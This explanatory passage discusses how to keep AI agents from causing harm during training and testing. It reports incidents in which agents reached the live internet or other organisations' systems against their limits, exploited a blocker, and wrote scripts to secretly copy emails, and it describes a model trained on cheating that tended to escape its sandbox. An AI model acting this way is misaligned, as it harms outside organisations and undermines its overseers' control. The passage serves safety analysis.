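Meta presents the rule as a supplement to other protections and acknowledges that it does not cover agents' own mistakes. It still helps against the attack it was designed for, because removing a permission doesn't depend on recognising the attack, as filtering does. Willison describes a study in which 14 researchers attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks after each failure. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of most of them had found attack success rates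 near zero.

### When trials reached real systems

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. They happened during cybersecurity tests in an outside organisation's environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, although Claude had been told it had none. Anthropic's preliminary explanation is that the models may have interpreted signs of a real network in a way that let them keep believing it was simulated. Anthropic also considers the models reckless because they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

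Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also paused its higher-risk training environments (each a task with its sandbox and grader) for several weeks, although the three incidents had occurred in testing. During the pause, Anthropic built a classifier, a program that flags attempts to leave the sandbox. The version used in tests blocks the flagged call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic modified the training version so that models would not be rewarded for evading it. The *Road Runner* agent had already demonstrated this danger by learning to exploit its Blocker. By the end of August, most of the training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

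The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests so agents could download tools. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* that agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI took the 19 unauthorized actions. According to OpenAI, the institute had specified which simulated networks the agents could attack but not how they could use the internet. Anthropic now asks testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

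Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report on an incident during a training run on September 20. An agent had to identify facts about a person who had written a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent reached a public chatbot on the live internet. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more, 14 of which contained clues from the task. The known effect on the outside service was small, but OpenAI had based its safety case for the run on the assumptions that the agent could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did.

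The monitoring produced an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. A person stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI also reported that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A penalty comes after an attempt, so it can only make later attempts less likely.

OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It added two independent controls, either of which would have prevented the access, and then had teams of agents look for other weaknesses. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, and the company fixed these weaknesses before it resumed training on October 1. The 11 days in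 the title are counted from the incident, although Condon dates the announcement of the wider pause to September 25.

OpenAI resumed training with internet access barred, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

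*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) mentions other incidents, in which agents read a research organisation's nonpublic data and altered another organisation's database during training or testing.

### Predicting what a call will do

An agent could avoid some harmful trials if it, or another model, first predicted the result of each call. Anthropic has used such predictions to test models. In one experiment, it trained a model on 80 real training environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. It then tested the model in scenarios that drew on the summer's incidents, with a second language model making up the reply to every tool call. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems belonging to others. Neither the same model before this training nor any of several publicly available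 models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity scenarios.

No real system was at risk, so the researchers could observe harmful sequences from start to finish. The comparison is good evidence that rewarding cheating made this model more dangerous. It is weaker evidence about how often a model would do the same on a real system, because the invented replies may differ from a real server's, and the model may notice the difference.

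Using predictions to decide which calls to allow is harder, because the predictor needs correct information about what each call will affect. If it treated a real network as simulated, as Claude may have, it would predict no harm from attacking that network. The predictor also has to take earlier calls into account. Willison (2026) describes a coding agent that started a malicious program and then detected it. The classifier that approved the agent's commands had allowed the program to start, but it blocked the command that would have stopped it. A command to stop a program may be harmful or may be a repair, depending on the program.

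Harmful calls are also rare, so even an accurate predictor can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a training run contains a million calls, ten of them harmful. A predictor that catches 95% of harmful calls and flags 1% of harmless ones would catch nine or ten harmful calls and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A person who reviews a thousand false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alarm. Anthropic had a related problem with its automated checks of training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

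It takes less work to check only the calls that the agent can't undo. A database can often reverse a change before anyone relies on it, but nobody can undo an email once the recipient has read it. An agent may therefore write a dangerous program without doing damage if something stops it from running the program. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to copy outgoing emails secretly to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

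### Open-ended actions, unseen damage and many copies

The two-armed robot has twenty commands, so an engineer can at least list every pair of them. A software agent that can run code has no such list, because one call can contain any program. The actions it uses in practice can also change when a developer replaces the model but keeps the same tools. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, while a new one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. Tests that found no problems in the earlier models were therefore little evidence of how the new one would behave.

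Developers can still apply the principle behind a safe action model at the boundary of the sandbox, by forbidding every outside connection they have not approved. Anthropic now asks testers to allow only the connection to the model itself by default. Like a safe action model, this rule blocks useful actions, so the agent can't practise tasks that need the live internet.

Damage done by software agents is harder to detect than a collision between two robot arms. Agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between July 11 and 13. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on July 19. By October, after reviewing past activity, it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. If a training run had used a damage signal based on what OpenAI knew at the time, the signal would have been 0 for many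 of those actions, and the agent would have learned to treat them as harmless.

Running many copies of an agent makes this worse, because many can make the same mistake before anyone notices the first one. Under the strict bandit rule, a single learner drops an action after it causes damage once. But if 1,000 copies each try a call once before they share their results, a call that does damage 5% of the time would cause damage about 50 times, and a call that always does damage would cause it 1,000 times.

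The same copies can learn quickly when their sandboxes are sealed. If all 1,000 trials are clean and independent, the rule for clean trials gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the probability of damage. One robot could take weeks to reach the same result. The bound covers only damage that the sandbox can register.
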